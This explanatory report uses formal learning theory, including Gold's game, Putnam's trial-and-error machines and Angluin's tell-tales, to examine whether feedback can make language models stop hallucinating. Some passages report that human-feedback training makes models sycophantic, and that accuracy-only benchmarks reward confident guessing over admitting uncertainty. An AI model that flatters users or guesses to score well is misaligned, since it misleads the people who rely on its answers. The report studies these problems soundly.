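# Can Feedback and Correction Make a Model Truthful in the Limit?

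## The claim that correction will remove a model's errors, and how to test it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the program until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. In post-training, they shape its answers. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

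Such models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. None said it didn't know; one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

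An obvious way to fix a model's errors is to keep telling it when it is wrong. The argument is that each correction removes a mistake, so enough corrections should remove them all. Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which truths a learner can settle on and from what evidence, offers a way to test this argument.

### Predictions about feedback

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought there was "quite a high chance" that RLHF would "address hallucinations completely". He said this shortly before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in a conversation transcribed in HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*. He described RLHF as a way of telling the model "don't do this again" after each bad output. His confidence rested on the view that pretrained models already know what they need to know about the world, and only their outputs need work.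 But he was unsure whether the model would really learn, and said "let's find out".

The IEEE Spectrum article *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (2023) contrasted this confidence with the doubts of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Turing Post's summary of the article, LeCun held that human feedback alone would not solve the problem. The interviewer in the HackerNoon transcript says LeCun's reason is that language models lack an underlying, non-linguistic model of the world to refer to. If so, correction changes the answers without removing the source of the errors.

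That summer, O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will ...*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington as saying, "This isn't fixable." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected hallucination to be in "a much, much better place" within one and a half to two years. Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, doubted that models would ever be perfect but thought they would probably keep improving.

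Two later statements look like a flat contradiction, although they come out of the same research. In September 2025 OpenAI listed the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions and answered: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." In November 2026 Santosh Vempala, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote the research behind OpenAI's explainer, told the university's news service, in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". ("LLM" is short for large language model.)

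Vempala and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. Vempala argues that a model that has not seen every fact will face questions it can answer only by guessing, while OpenAI argues that it need not guess. The mathematics in Kalai and colleagues' paper is consistent with both claims. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. But this bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, before post-training has changed them. It does not apply to a program that completes every sentence with "I don't know", which produces no falsehoods.

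These forecasts also differ in strength. Sutskever's "completely" means that errors will end. Altman and Orlick expected only that errors would become rarer, which is a weaker claim, because a model that errs on its 10th answer, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on errs ever more rarely but never stops. A model whose last error is its millionth answer makes only finitely many errors, yet somebody who watches it give its two-millionth answer may be unable to tell that the last error has passed. A hospital deciding whether to let a model advise patients needs to know that the model is already reliable, which is a stronger requirement than that its errors will eventually end.

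### The argument, step by step

The expectation that correction will make a model truthful rests on reasoning of roughly this kind:

1. The truth is among the hypotheses the learner can reach.
2. For every falsehood the model would assert, someone finds it at some time.
3. The verdicts are right.
4. Corrections stick.
5. So from some time on there are no errors.
6. So people can then rely on the model.

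Lines 1 to 4 are premises, and people who doubt the conclusion usually doubt one of them. Sutskever's remark about what pretrained models already know is a defence of premise 1. That premise can fail in a simple way, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with a classifier that can only draw straight lines but has to mark off a circular region. More examples will not help the classifier, because no straight line can match a circular boundary.

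Bender's objection bears on premise 2. In the interview with O'Brien, Bender allowed that developers can tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. If that is correct, the remaining errors are the ones human checkers are worst at finding, and a fall in reported errors is poor evidence about the unreported ones.

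Premise 3 is doubtful when the people giving the verdicts prefer something other than truth. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, training on human feedback causes sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them.

Premise 4 needs more than a model that retains what its trainers taught it, because other pressures in development can pull the other way. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens now. Many techniques reduce hallucination, feedback among them, but developers mostly choose between models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and on that measure "I don't know" earns as little as a false answer. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

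| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model makes about a third as many errors, and a ranking by accuracy puts it second.

Even if all four premises hold, line 5 does not follow from premises 2 to 4 alone. Premise 2 implies that for every falsehood x there is a time t by which someone has found x, but line 5 requires a single time t by which the learner has dropped every falsehood. If there are finitely many falsehoods, this difference does not matter, because one can wait for the last discovery. If there are infinitely many, there may be no last discovery, and correction may go on forever. To reach line 5, the argument must therefore rely on premise 1 to let one correction remove many falsehoods at once. How far this works depends on what the hypotheses are and what evidence the learner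 receives, so the argument needs a setting that specifies both.

### The game

Mark Gold devised the setting in 1967 as a model of language learning, and Dana Angluin worked out its limits in 1980. Kleinberg and Mullainathan revived it as a model of text generation in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). In this setting, the learner faces an unknown "language", meaning any set of strings. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Sous and colleagues treat the strings as statements and each language as the set of statements that are accurate in a possible world, which makes the game about truth.

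The game has two players, an adversary and a learner. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate sets of statements, L_1, L_2, L_3, ..., called the *hypothesis class*. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the *truth set* K, the set of all true statements in the domain. A *hallucination* is any statement a model produces that lies outside K. At each step t = 1, 2, 3, ..., the adversary reveals one more piece of data and the learner responds. The learner can work out whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate, but it cannot check whether a statement belongs to K because it does not know which candidate K is.

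The rest of this report uses one hypothesis class, the *cut-off example*, as its running case. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the even-numbered statements are true, and the odd-numbered ones are either true up to some point or all true. For each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the candidate K_n contains all even numbers and the odd numbers up to 2n − 1, while K_∞ contains all numbers.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Later odd numbers |
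|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_1 | true | true | false | true | false | true | false | true | all false |
| K_2 | true | true | true | true | false | true | false | true | all false |
| K_3 | true | true | true | true | true | true | false | true | all false |
| K_∞ | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | all true |

For example, suppose the even-numbered statements are sums in arithmetic and the odd-numbered ones are claims that a certain comet returns a first time, a second time, a third time, and so on. Under K_3 the comet breaks up after its third return, while under K_∞ it keeps coming back. Each candidate contains the one before it, and K_∞ contains them all.

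The example shows what premise 1 contributes. Suppose the truth is K_3 and the learner starts from K_∞, so it counts infinitely many falsehoods as true: 7, 9, 11 and so on. A learner that struck these out one at a time, as someone found them, would never finish, but one that reasons about the whole hypothesis class needs to be told only that 7 is false. That rules out K_∞ and every K_n from K_4 upwards, which removes all the falsehoods at once.

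### What the learner gets to see

The kind of data matters as much as the hypothesis class. With *positive data*, the adversary presents only true statements, in any order and with any repetitions, but must eventually present every true statement. If K is K_3, the stream might begin 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 10. The number 7 will never appear, but the learner cannot tell at any step whether a missing statement will appear later or not at all. Positive data are an idealised form of pretraining, where, as OpenAI points out, the text has no true-or-false labels.

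*Labelled data* include every statement in the domain, each correctly marked true or false. The learner eventually reads that statement 7 is false. Premises 2 and 3 hold in their strongest form, since someone checks every statement and is never wrong.

A *counterexample* is a false statement, returned to the learner, that the learner's current hypothesis counts as true. If K is K_3 and the learner guesses K_5, the only counterexamples are 7 and 9. The guess K_2 is also wrong, because it leaves out 5, but it has no counterexamples, since everything in it is true. This kind of correction can therefore expose false assertions but not omissions.

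Real feedback resembles counterexamples more than labelled data, because raters mostly judge what the model happens to produce. The theorem on labelled data that Karbasi and colleagues present as theoretical support for RLHF therefore supports it only loosely. Their labels eventually cover the entire domain, and no team of raters comes close to labelling that much.

### Three tasks

"Becoming truthful" can mean several things in this game.

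- **Finding the truth set.** At each step the learner names a candidate. It achieves *identification in the limit* if there is a step t* from which every guess it makes is correct. In the cut-off example it must settle on K_3 if the truth is K_3, and on K_∞ if the truth is K_∞.
- **Producing only truths.** At each step the learner outputs a statement. It achieves *generation in the limit* if there is a step t* from which every output is true and has not yet appeared in the data. In the cut-off example this is easy, since a learner that sticks to unseen even numbers never errs. It also never mentions the comet. The learner has bought its perfect record by giving up *breadth*, that is, how much of the truth set it is able to state.
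- **Judging whether a given model errs.** The adversary also fixes a set G, the statements some model produces. The learner sees data about K, may ask finitely many questions at each step about what is in G, and must say whether all of G lies inside K. It succeeds if from some step on its verdict is right. A model that produces exactly the statements in K_5 hallucinates if the truth is K_3 and is faultless if the truth is K_7.

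Line 5 of the argument requires the second task, generation, or the first, identification, which would make generation possible. Line 6 comes closer to the third, judging a model, because relying on a model requires sound judgement of its errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, with positive data, generation is possible for every countable hypothesis class, whereas identification fails for many simple ones. Karbasi and colleagues show that judging a model from such data is exactly as hard as identification.

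None of the three definitions specifies how large the step t* is or requires the learner to detect when it has reached that step.

### What the game leaves out

In the basic game, the learner gets no prompts and chooses what to state. A chatbot has to respond to whatever a user asks, so it cannot avoid a question by stating an unrelated truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of a string at each step and the learner must complete it validly. Karbasi and colleagues leave the prompted case to future work.

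The game also doesn't allow for vagueness or degrees of truth, because every statement is either in K or outside it. Much of what a chatbot produces can't be sorted this way. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination is hard even to define for responses containing several vague claims, and they too avoid the problem by assuming a fixed set of errors. The learner also can't answer "I don't know", at least in the generation task, where it must produce a new truth at every step. Counting abstentions as true statements would allow that answer, but then a learner could succeed by abstaining for ever.

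Other simplifications favour the learner. It has unlimited time and computing power, and the basic data contain no mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues chose these terms so that an impossibility result would reflect the task itself and not the limits of present technology. The adversary's freedom to order the data works against the learner, since real text does not arrive in the most misleading order possible, but they report that their results carry over to data drawn at random. Positive results deserve more caution, because a proof that a learner succeeds in this game relies on clean data and unlimited computation, which a real model lacks.

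## Reaching the truth without being able to tell

A learner in Gold's game is a function that takes the finite sequence of data received so far and returns a candidate from the hypothesis class. It *identifies the class in the limit* if, whichever candidate is the truth set and whatever order the data arrive in, it returns the truth set at every step from some step t* onward.

The step t* can vary with the truth set and the order of the data, and nothing signals when it has been reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes this point with a phrase from William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

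Gold also described two stricter standards, according to the Wikipedia article *Language identification in the limit*. In *fixed-time identification*, the learner has to be right by a step set in advance, say the thousandth. In *finite identification*, it may take as long as it needs, but it has to announce when it is done, and the announcement must be correct. Neither is possible in the cut-off example, even with labelled data. Suppose the comet returns for ever, so that the truth is K_∞, and the learner announces this after some number of labels. A comet that broke up just after the latest return those labels cover would have produced the same labels, so the learner would have made the same announcement and been wrong.

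An error rate that tends to zero is a weaker standard, because errors can keep getting rarer without ever stopping. Suppose a model's t-th answer is wrong with probability 1/t, independently of its other answers. On average it makes about 14 errors in its first million answers and about 2.3 more each time the number of answers grows tenfold, and the errors continue forever with probability 1. Statisticians usually have to settle for this kind of standard. For instance, a test of whether a coin is fair counts as successful if its chance of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the number of tosses grows.

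### Machines that change their answers

Limiting how many times the learner can switch hypotheses gives a standard between finite identification and identification in the limit. The standard comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who asked in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) what a computer could decide if it were free to change its answer.

An ordinary decision procedure prints "yes" or "no" and stops. Putnam's machine may print several answers to the same question, but only finitely many, and the last is always correct. There is no general way to tell whether a given answer is the last. Formally, a property P is a *trial-and-error predicate* if there is a computable function f(x, y), where x is the question and y is the time, that settles on 1 as y grows if x has the property and on 0 if x lacks it.

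The halting problem shows what this freedom adds. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case. A trial-and-error machine, however, always ends on the right answer. It prints "no, this program never stops", starts running the program, and prints "yes" if the program stops. But while its latest answer is "no", the program might still stop. Putnam wrote of such procedures that even after reaching the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

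There is an exception when the number of changes has a known limit. Putnam calls P a *k-trial predicate* if some machine settles it with at most k changes of answer, where k is the same for every input. Halting is a 1-trial predicate. Once the machine has switched from "no" to "yes", it has no changes left, so "yes" is its final answer and must be right. A machine that still shows "no" can still change its answer. The "no" may well be right, but the limit on changes doesn't guarantee it.

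A machine deciding whether a program prints exactly one line may have to change its answer twice, from "no" to "yes" at the first line and back to "no" at the second. The "yes" is provisional, and only the second "no" is final. This reasoning works only for someone who knows k, the maximum number of changes, in advance. If a machine changes its answer five times and then never again, someone who knows of no limit can't tell that the fifth change was the last.

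Gold published the same idea in *Limiting recursion* (1965), in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as Putnam's paper. Gold's algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses, and it solves a problem "in the limit" if, after some finite point, every guess is the same correct answer. Gold called a set *limiting recursive* if such an algorithm can decide it. Putnam's machine may stop producing output after its last answer, while Gold's repeats that answer for ever, but Putnam points out that this makes no difference to what the machines can decide.

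Both definitions treat each question separately. *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (Kelly and Glymour, 1989) distinguishes an inquirer who arrives at the complete truth "all at once" from one who eventually settles every sentence, possibly at a different time for each. A learner that removes infinitely many falsehoods one at a time meets only the second standard, but line 5 of the argument about correction requires the first.

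### What evidence can prove and what it can rule out

Whether a learner can ever be certain depends on the hypothesis as well as the learner. In the standard example, an ornithologist inspects ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black, assuming that a non-black raven, if there is one, will eventually turn up.

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations will rule out every alternative. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable because one white raven proves it. A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations will rule it out. "All ravens are black" is refutable because one white raven disproves it, but it is not verifiable, since the next raven might always be white. A hypothesis that is both verifiable and refutable, such as "the first raven is black", is *decidable*. All three properties depend on which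 alternatives are being considered, so the ornithologist's assumptions affect what the evidence can prove.

An ornithologist who says "all ravens are black" until a non-black raven appears, and "not all ravens are black" afterwards, identifies the truth in the limit. A sceptic who never goes beyond the evidence does not, because if all ravens are black, the sceptic never gives an answer.

A learner can identify some hypotheses that are neither verifiable nor refutable. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either colour could be the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule that works: start with either guess, and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. It works because the exceptions eventually run out, and the majority then grows without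 limit.

In the swan problem, no fixed number k limits how many times the learner may change its guess. An adversary can show white swans until the learner guesses "white", as any reliable learner eventually must, then black swans until it guesses "black", and repeat this as many times as it likes before settling on one colour. The learner will make finitely many errors, but nobody can know in advance how many, or be certain that any given guess is right.

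If exactly one hypothesis in a finite or countable list is true, then, by a theorem, some learner can identify it in the limit if and only if each hypothesis in the list is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. Such a disjunction has the form "A_1 or A_2 or A_3 or ...", where every A_i is refutable. For example, "all but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, ...", and each of these options is refutable. Observing a third black swan, for instance, refutes "at most two".

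The condition is sufficient because a learner can list the refutable pieces of all the hypotheses together and work through them in order. At each step, it guesses the hypothesis that contains the first piece the evidence has not yet refuted. Some piece in the list is the first true one, say the 40th. The 39 before it are false and refutable, so the evidence eventually refutes each of them, and after that the learner never changes its guess. This version of the argument for correction works because only finitely many false pieces come before the first true one, so there is a last correction.

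The condition is also necessary, and some natural questions fail it. Suppose a perfect checker marks each of a model's answers right or wrong, and an observer must decide whether the errors will ever stop. If any sequence of verdicts is possible, no observer can settle this even in the limit. An adversary can supply right answers until the observer says the errors will stop, which a reliable observer must say at some point because the right answers might continue for ever. The adversary then supplies one wrong answer, returns to right ones, and repeats this without end. The errors never stop, but the observer says infinitely often that they will. Establishing line 5 therefore requires some knowledge of how the model learns, because watching its outputs is not enough, even with perfect marking.

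### Certainty in the cut-off example

With labelled data, the cut-off example satisfies the theorem's condition in the simplest way, because every candidate is refutable as it stands. K_3 implies that statement 5 is true and statement 7 is false. If K_3 is not the truth, one of those statements will get the opposite label. K_∞ implies that every statement is true, so a single "false" label refutes it.

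The learner can therefore guess K_∞ until it sees a false statement, then make no guess until the labels rule out all but one candidate. If the truth is K_3, a run might go as follows.

| Label revealed | Candidates still possible | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 is true | all | K_∞ |
| 1 is true | all | K_∞ |
| 11 is false | K_1 to K_5 | none |
| 5 is true | K_3, K_4, K_5 | none |
| 4 is true | K_3, K_4, K_5 | none |
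| 7 is false | K_3 | K_3 |

After the sixth label the learner is certain, because no other candidate fits. For every K_n with n greater than 1, the learner becomes certain in the same way once it has the labels for 2n − 1 and 2n + 1. For K_1 the label for 3 is enough. So each K_n is decidable.

If the truth is K_∞, the comet returns for ever and the learner's first guess is right. But the learner can never be certain, because any finite number of labels, all of them "true", also fits infinitely many candidates in which the comet breaks up later. K_∞ is therefore refutable but not verifiable, like "all ravens are black". In Putnam's terms, the learner needs at most one change of mind, and it can be certain only after making that change, which never happens if K_∞ is true.

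### The objection from the long run

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) defended scientific inference much as people now defend the correction of models. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces the tradition of judging methods by whether they converge to the truth back to Peirce. In one of Peirce's examples, an ancient Greek has seen the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Peirce held that such a conclusion may be wrong, but that "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, calls this the self-correcting thesis, and cites Nicholas Rescher's judgement that even sympathetic commentators criticised it more severely than any other part of Peirce's philosophy of science.

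One difficulty is that finding an error and finding a better replacement are separate abilities. Mayo notes that Larry Laudan distinguished a strong version of the thesis from a weaker one. The weaker version holds that science can determine whether a given alternative is closer to the truth than a theory it has refuted, but doesn't specify where the alternative comes from. In Gold's game, it comes from the hypothesis class, as premise 1 assumes.

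Another difficulty is how long a method may take to get near the truth. Hans Reichenbach, Putnam's teacher, defended a simple rule that estimates an event's long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. If the observed frequency approaches a limit, the rule's estimates approach it too. On Lin's account, Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that a requirement on the long run doesn't constrain the short run, which is what people care about. Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon pressed the same point. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, illustrates it with a rule that puts the probability of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever the coin does, but reaches the same limit as Reichenbach's rule because it switches to that rule afterwards.

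Schulte gives a general proof that convergence is compatible with any guess on any finite evidence. Given any learner that identifies the truth in the limit, any finite body of evidence e, and any hypothesis H, however absurd, a second learner can guess H on e and otherwise copy the first. The two differ only on e, so the second also identifies the truth in the limit. In the cut-off example, a learner could guess K_1 for a million steps, even with the comet's fiftieth return already on record, and still satisfy the definition.

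If a developer claims only that a language model will become truthful in the limit, then no record of errors, however long, can therefore contradict the claim. A record with no errors so far doesn't show that the claim is true either.

### Counting changes of mind

The reply to Carnap accepts that convergence alone is too weak and adds a second requirement. Lin traces the idea to Putnam's 1965 paper, and Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte worked it out in detail. In *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001), Schulte compares only learners that are sure to reach the truth, and prefers those that change their minds the fewest times in the worst case.

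This restricts a learner's current guess. Suppose a learner in the cut-off example has read that 1, 3 and 5 are true, has seen no false statement, and guesses K_3. If "true" labels keep coming, it must eventually switch to K_∞, or it would be wrong forever if the comet always returns. A "false" label may then arrive and force a second change. A learner that guesses K_∞ from the start never needs more than one change. So as long as every label is "true", a learner that makes at most one change in the worst case may guess K_∞ or withhold its guess, but it may not guess any K_n.

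Schulte credits Kelly with first noticing this, in a problem with the same structure. The emeralds examined are either all green, or green up to some point and blue afterwards, and the best learner outputs "all green" until a blue one appears.

When the number of changes a problem needs has a finite limit, that limit can be calculated in rounds. The first round removes every verifiable hypothesis. Some of the remaining hypotheses may then become verifiable because they have fewer rivals. The next round removes these, and the process continues until no hypotheses are left. In the worst case, the best learner needs one change for each round after the first. In the cut-off example, the first round removes every K_n and the second removes K_∞, which has no rivals by then, so the limit is one change.

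The reply meets the objection that convergence leaves present guesses wholly unconstrained, but it constrains only what the learner guesses, not when. A learner may withhold its guess for a billion steps and still change its mind at most once. Schulte shows why delay can be tempting with the example of researchers who believe that some computer program can match human intelligence and try one program after another. After each failure, trying one more before giving up might spare them a retraction. If they reason this way every time, they never abandon the belief, even if it is false. A developer who always expects the next round of corrections to be the last is in the same position.

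Adding speed as an aim can settle when a learner should guess. Schulte calls a learner *data-minimal* if no other reliable learner is at least as fast on every stream and faster on some. Such a learner never withholds a guess. In the emerald problem, the only rule that is both data-minimal and best at avoiding changes of mind is to say "all green" at once and keep saying it until a blue emerald appears. In other problems the two aims conflict. If the colour can change only at one known date, waiting until that date avoids all changes of mind, while guessing earlier risks one.

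The reply also requires a finite limit on the number of changes. In the swan problem, every reliable learner has an unlimited worst case, so comparing worst cases cannot show that one is better than another. Mathematicians have extended the counting to infinite ordinals, which lets them rank learners in some of these problems, but an observer cannot tell from an infinite ordinal how many changes remain.

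How much the reply restricts present guesses also depends on which changes count. Lin asks for *stability*, meaning that a learner that has reached the truth never abandons it. In the raven problem, this forbids predicting a non-black raven after seeing only black ones. It is much more lenient in the emerald problem, where a learner may predict that the next emerald will be blue, see a green one, predict blue again, and continue like this for a long time. Each step replaces one falsehood with another, so the learner has not abandoned any truth.

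Fewer changes of mind do not guarantee fewer false statements. If the comet will break up after its third return, the learner with the fewest changes of mind starts by counting infinitely many false statements as true. A more timid learner could start from K_1 and add a return only after reading that it happened. It would never count a false statement as true, but if the comet returns forever, it would keep changing its mind and never identify K_∞. The timid learner may well be the better model for a chatbot, though it ranks lower in the theory of changes of mind.

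The most serious gap is that a learner can make any number of errors even if it changes its mind only a limited number of times. Schulte proves that a reliable learner with a bounded number of errors exists only if the evidence is certain to establish the right answer conclusively at some point. The cut-off example doesn't meet this condition because of K_∞. Any reliable learner must eventually guess K_∞ if all the labels are "true", and the adversary can then withhold the first "false" label for any number of steps. Every guess during those steps is wrong, though the learner changes its mind only once. To guarantee the right answer by a fixed date, there must also be a step, known in advance, by which the evidence will have settled the question whatever the truth is.

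So the reply gives a designer a reason to prefer one guess over others, but no reason to believe that the guess is true. Peirce called accepting a claim merely because nothing has turned up against it "as weak an inference as any that I would not positively condemn". On Mayo's reading, Peirce's better kind of evidence comes from passing a test that would very probably have exposed the error if there had been one. By that standard, a long run without reported falsehoods supports trust in a model only if its checkers would probably have caught any that occurred.

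## Learning from true statements alone

In the cut-off example, a learner with labelled data needs to change its mind at most once. No learner can identify the truth set from positive data, even with the same candidates and equal power, because no statements are labelled "false".

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a hypothesis class in the limit from positive data if the class contains every finite set of statements and at least one infinite set. If the class contains only the finite sets, a learner can succeed by always guessing exactly the set of statements it has seen, because its guess is correct from the step when the last new statement arrives. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, point out that the theorem rules out learning many familiar classes from positive data, including the regular and the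 context-free languages, which computer scientists use to describe search patterns and the grammar of programming languages.

### The adversary who waits

The proof takes any learner that identifies every finite set and constructs a stream on which the learner fails to identify the infinite set. Let the members of the infinite set be x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on.

1. The adversary presents x_1 over and over until the learner guesses {x_1}. The learner must do so at some point, because x_1, x_1, x_1, ... is a complete stream for {x_1}.
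2. The adversary then presents x_2 over and over until the learner guesses {x_1, x_2}. This must also happen, because otherwise the adversary could go on for ever and produce a complete stream for {x_1, x_2} on which the learner fails.
3. The adversary continues with x_3, x_4 and so on, waiting each time for the matching guess.

The resulting stream contains every member of the infinite set and nothing else, so it is a valid stream for that set. But the learner makes a wrong, finite guess infinitely often and never settles. The truth is the infinite set from the start, and only the order of the data depends on the learner's guesses.

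Every candidate in the cut-off example is infinite, because each contains all the even numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. The same proof still works, because it needs only a chain of growing candidates and one more candidate that is their union.

| Stage | The adversary presents | It waits for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 2, 4, 6, ... | K_1 |
| 2 | 3, then the next even numbers | K_2 |
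| 3 | 5, then the next even numbers | K_3 |
| n | 2n − 1, then the next even numbers | K_n |

Every stage ends, because if stage n went on for ever, it would produce a complete stream for K_n. If the adversary includes at least one new even number in each stage, every number eventually appears, so the truth is K_∞ and the comet returns for ever. Yet the learner concludes infinitely often that it has just seen the last return.

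### Guesses that are too large

A learner could avoid this problem by guessing K_∞ sooner, for instance after reading the odd numbers from 1 to 199, but those data also fit K_100. If K_100 is the truth, the learner counts 201, 203 and infinitely many other false statements as true. It will never read anything that contradicts its guess, because K_∞ contains every statement in the stream.

Learning theorists say that a learner *overgeneralises* when it guesses a set that contains the whole truth set and more. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) write in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a learner that does this from positive data "will never see a counterexample". A guess that is too small is easier to correct. If the truth is K_5 and the learner guesses K_3, the number 7 will eventually appear in the data and refute the guess. Positive data therefore expose omissions but not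 false assertions, while counterexamples do the reverse.

The obvious precaution is to guess the smallest candidate that fits the data, which is called the subset principle. In the cut-off example, this gives the timid learner, which starts from K_1 and identifies every K_n but never K_∞.

A computer cannot always follow the principle. Lange and Zeugmann constructed a learnable class in which every successful computable learner must sometimes guess too much. For each computer program p, the class has a numbered list of statements, and one candidate is the whole list. If p stops after s steps, the class also has finite candidates, each an opening stretch of the list, the longest ending at statement s. A learner can run p while it reads the data, and guess the whole list unless p stops. This guess may be too large for a while. Before guessing the whole list, a learner that never guessed too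 much would have to establish that p will not stop at any later step, and such a learner could be used to solve the halting problem. The learner that runs p can recover from guessing too much only because running p gives it information that the true statements do not.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from positive data. Her condition requires every candidate to have a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a candidate L is a finite set T of statements in L such that no candidate that is a proper subset of L contains all of T. Once all of T has appeared in the data, the learner can guess L without risk of overgeneralising, because each of those smaller candidates leaves out a statement the learner has already read.

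In the cut-off example, {2n − 1} is a tell-tale for K_n, since none of the smaller candidates K_1 to K_(n−1) contains that number. K_∞ has no tell-tale, because every finite set T of numbers is contained in a smaller candidate. If 2m − 1 is the largest odd number in T, then K_m contains T, and if T has no odd numbers, K_1 contains it. The lack of a tell-tale for K_∞ is enough to make the class unlearnable, even though the infinitely many other candidates all have one.

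Lange and colleagues use an argument by Lenore and Manuel Blum to explain why learning is impossible without tell-tales. Suppose a learner identifies L. Then, after some finite run of data from L, no further statements from L can change its guess. Otherwise an adversary could present all of L while repeatedly provoking changes, and the learner would never settle. The statements in this finite run form a tell-tale. If a smaller candidate contained them all, an adversary could present the run and then the rest of that candidate, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing L for ever.

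Conversely, a learner that has the tell-tales can always guess the earliest candidate on its list that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a wrong candidate that comes before the truth set leaves out a true statement, that statement eventually appears and rules the candidate out. If it leaves out none, it is larger than the truth set, so its tell-tale includes a falsehood and never appears in full. Only finitely many candidates come before the truth set, so the learner eventually settles on the truth.

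This rule assumes that the learner can find the tell-tales. Angluin showed that the learner needs only a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale one by one, even if the procedure never indicates that a list is complete. The learner uses the members listed so far, and because each tell-tale is finite, the list eventually includes every member. If no such procedure exists, no computer program can identify the class, even if every candidate has a tell-tale.

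The mere existence of tell-tales guarantees a looser form of learning, which Lange and colleagues call behaviourally correct. From some step on, all the learner's hypotheses are correct, but it may switch forever between different descriptions of the same set. Its hypotheses may also have to be programs that list true statements but give no way to check whether a given statement will appear. If the learner must choose from a list of candidate sets whose membership it can check, as in Gold's game, the looser standard is no easier to meet. Kalavasis and colleagues say there is also no known general method for testing whether a class satisfies Angluin's condition, unless one assumes access to a powerful oracle.

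### Classes that a learner can identify

Suppose a comet is visible every i years, counting from some year 0, and historians find records of its appearances in no particular order. The candidates are the sets of multiples: M_1 contains all positive whole numbers, M_2 the even numbers, M_3 the multiples of 3, and so on. A learner can identify this class by guessing the greatest common divisor of the years it has seen. If the comet appears every six years, a run might look like this:

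| Year on record | Greatest common divisor so far | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | M_60 |
| 24 | 12 | M_12 |
| 18 | 6 | M_6 |
| 36 | 6 | M_6 |
| 6 | 6 | M_6 |

The rule works in general. If the truth is M_i, every year on record is a multiple of i. The greatest common divisor of these years is therefore also a multiple of i, so the learner's guess never includes a year in which the comet was absent. The year i eventually appears in the record, and from then on the greatest common divisor is exactly i.

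The first record also limits how many times the learner can change its guess. Each change removes at least one prime factor from the current guess, and since 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, a learner that starts from 60 changes its guess at most four times. A guess is certain to be final only if it is M_1. If the guess is M_6, for example, a record from year 33 would lower the greatest common divisor to 3.

In this class {i} is a tell-tale for M_i, since any set of multiples that contains i contains every multiple of i. The class also has *finite thickness*, a simpler condition of Angluin's, which means that each statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. The number 60 belongs to twelve candidates, one for each of its divisors. In the cut-off example, by contrast, the number 1 belongs to every candidate. Angluin proved that finite thickness is enough for identification. Karbasi and colleagues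 use the multiples as an example and remark that no hallucination detector exists for this class. This is mistaken, because the divisor rule identifies the class and, by their own theorem, every identifiable class has a detector.

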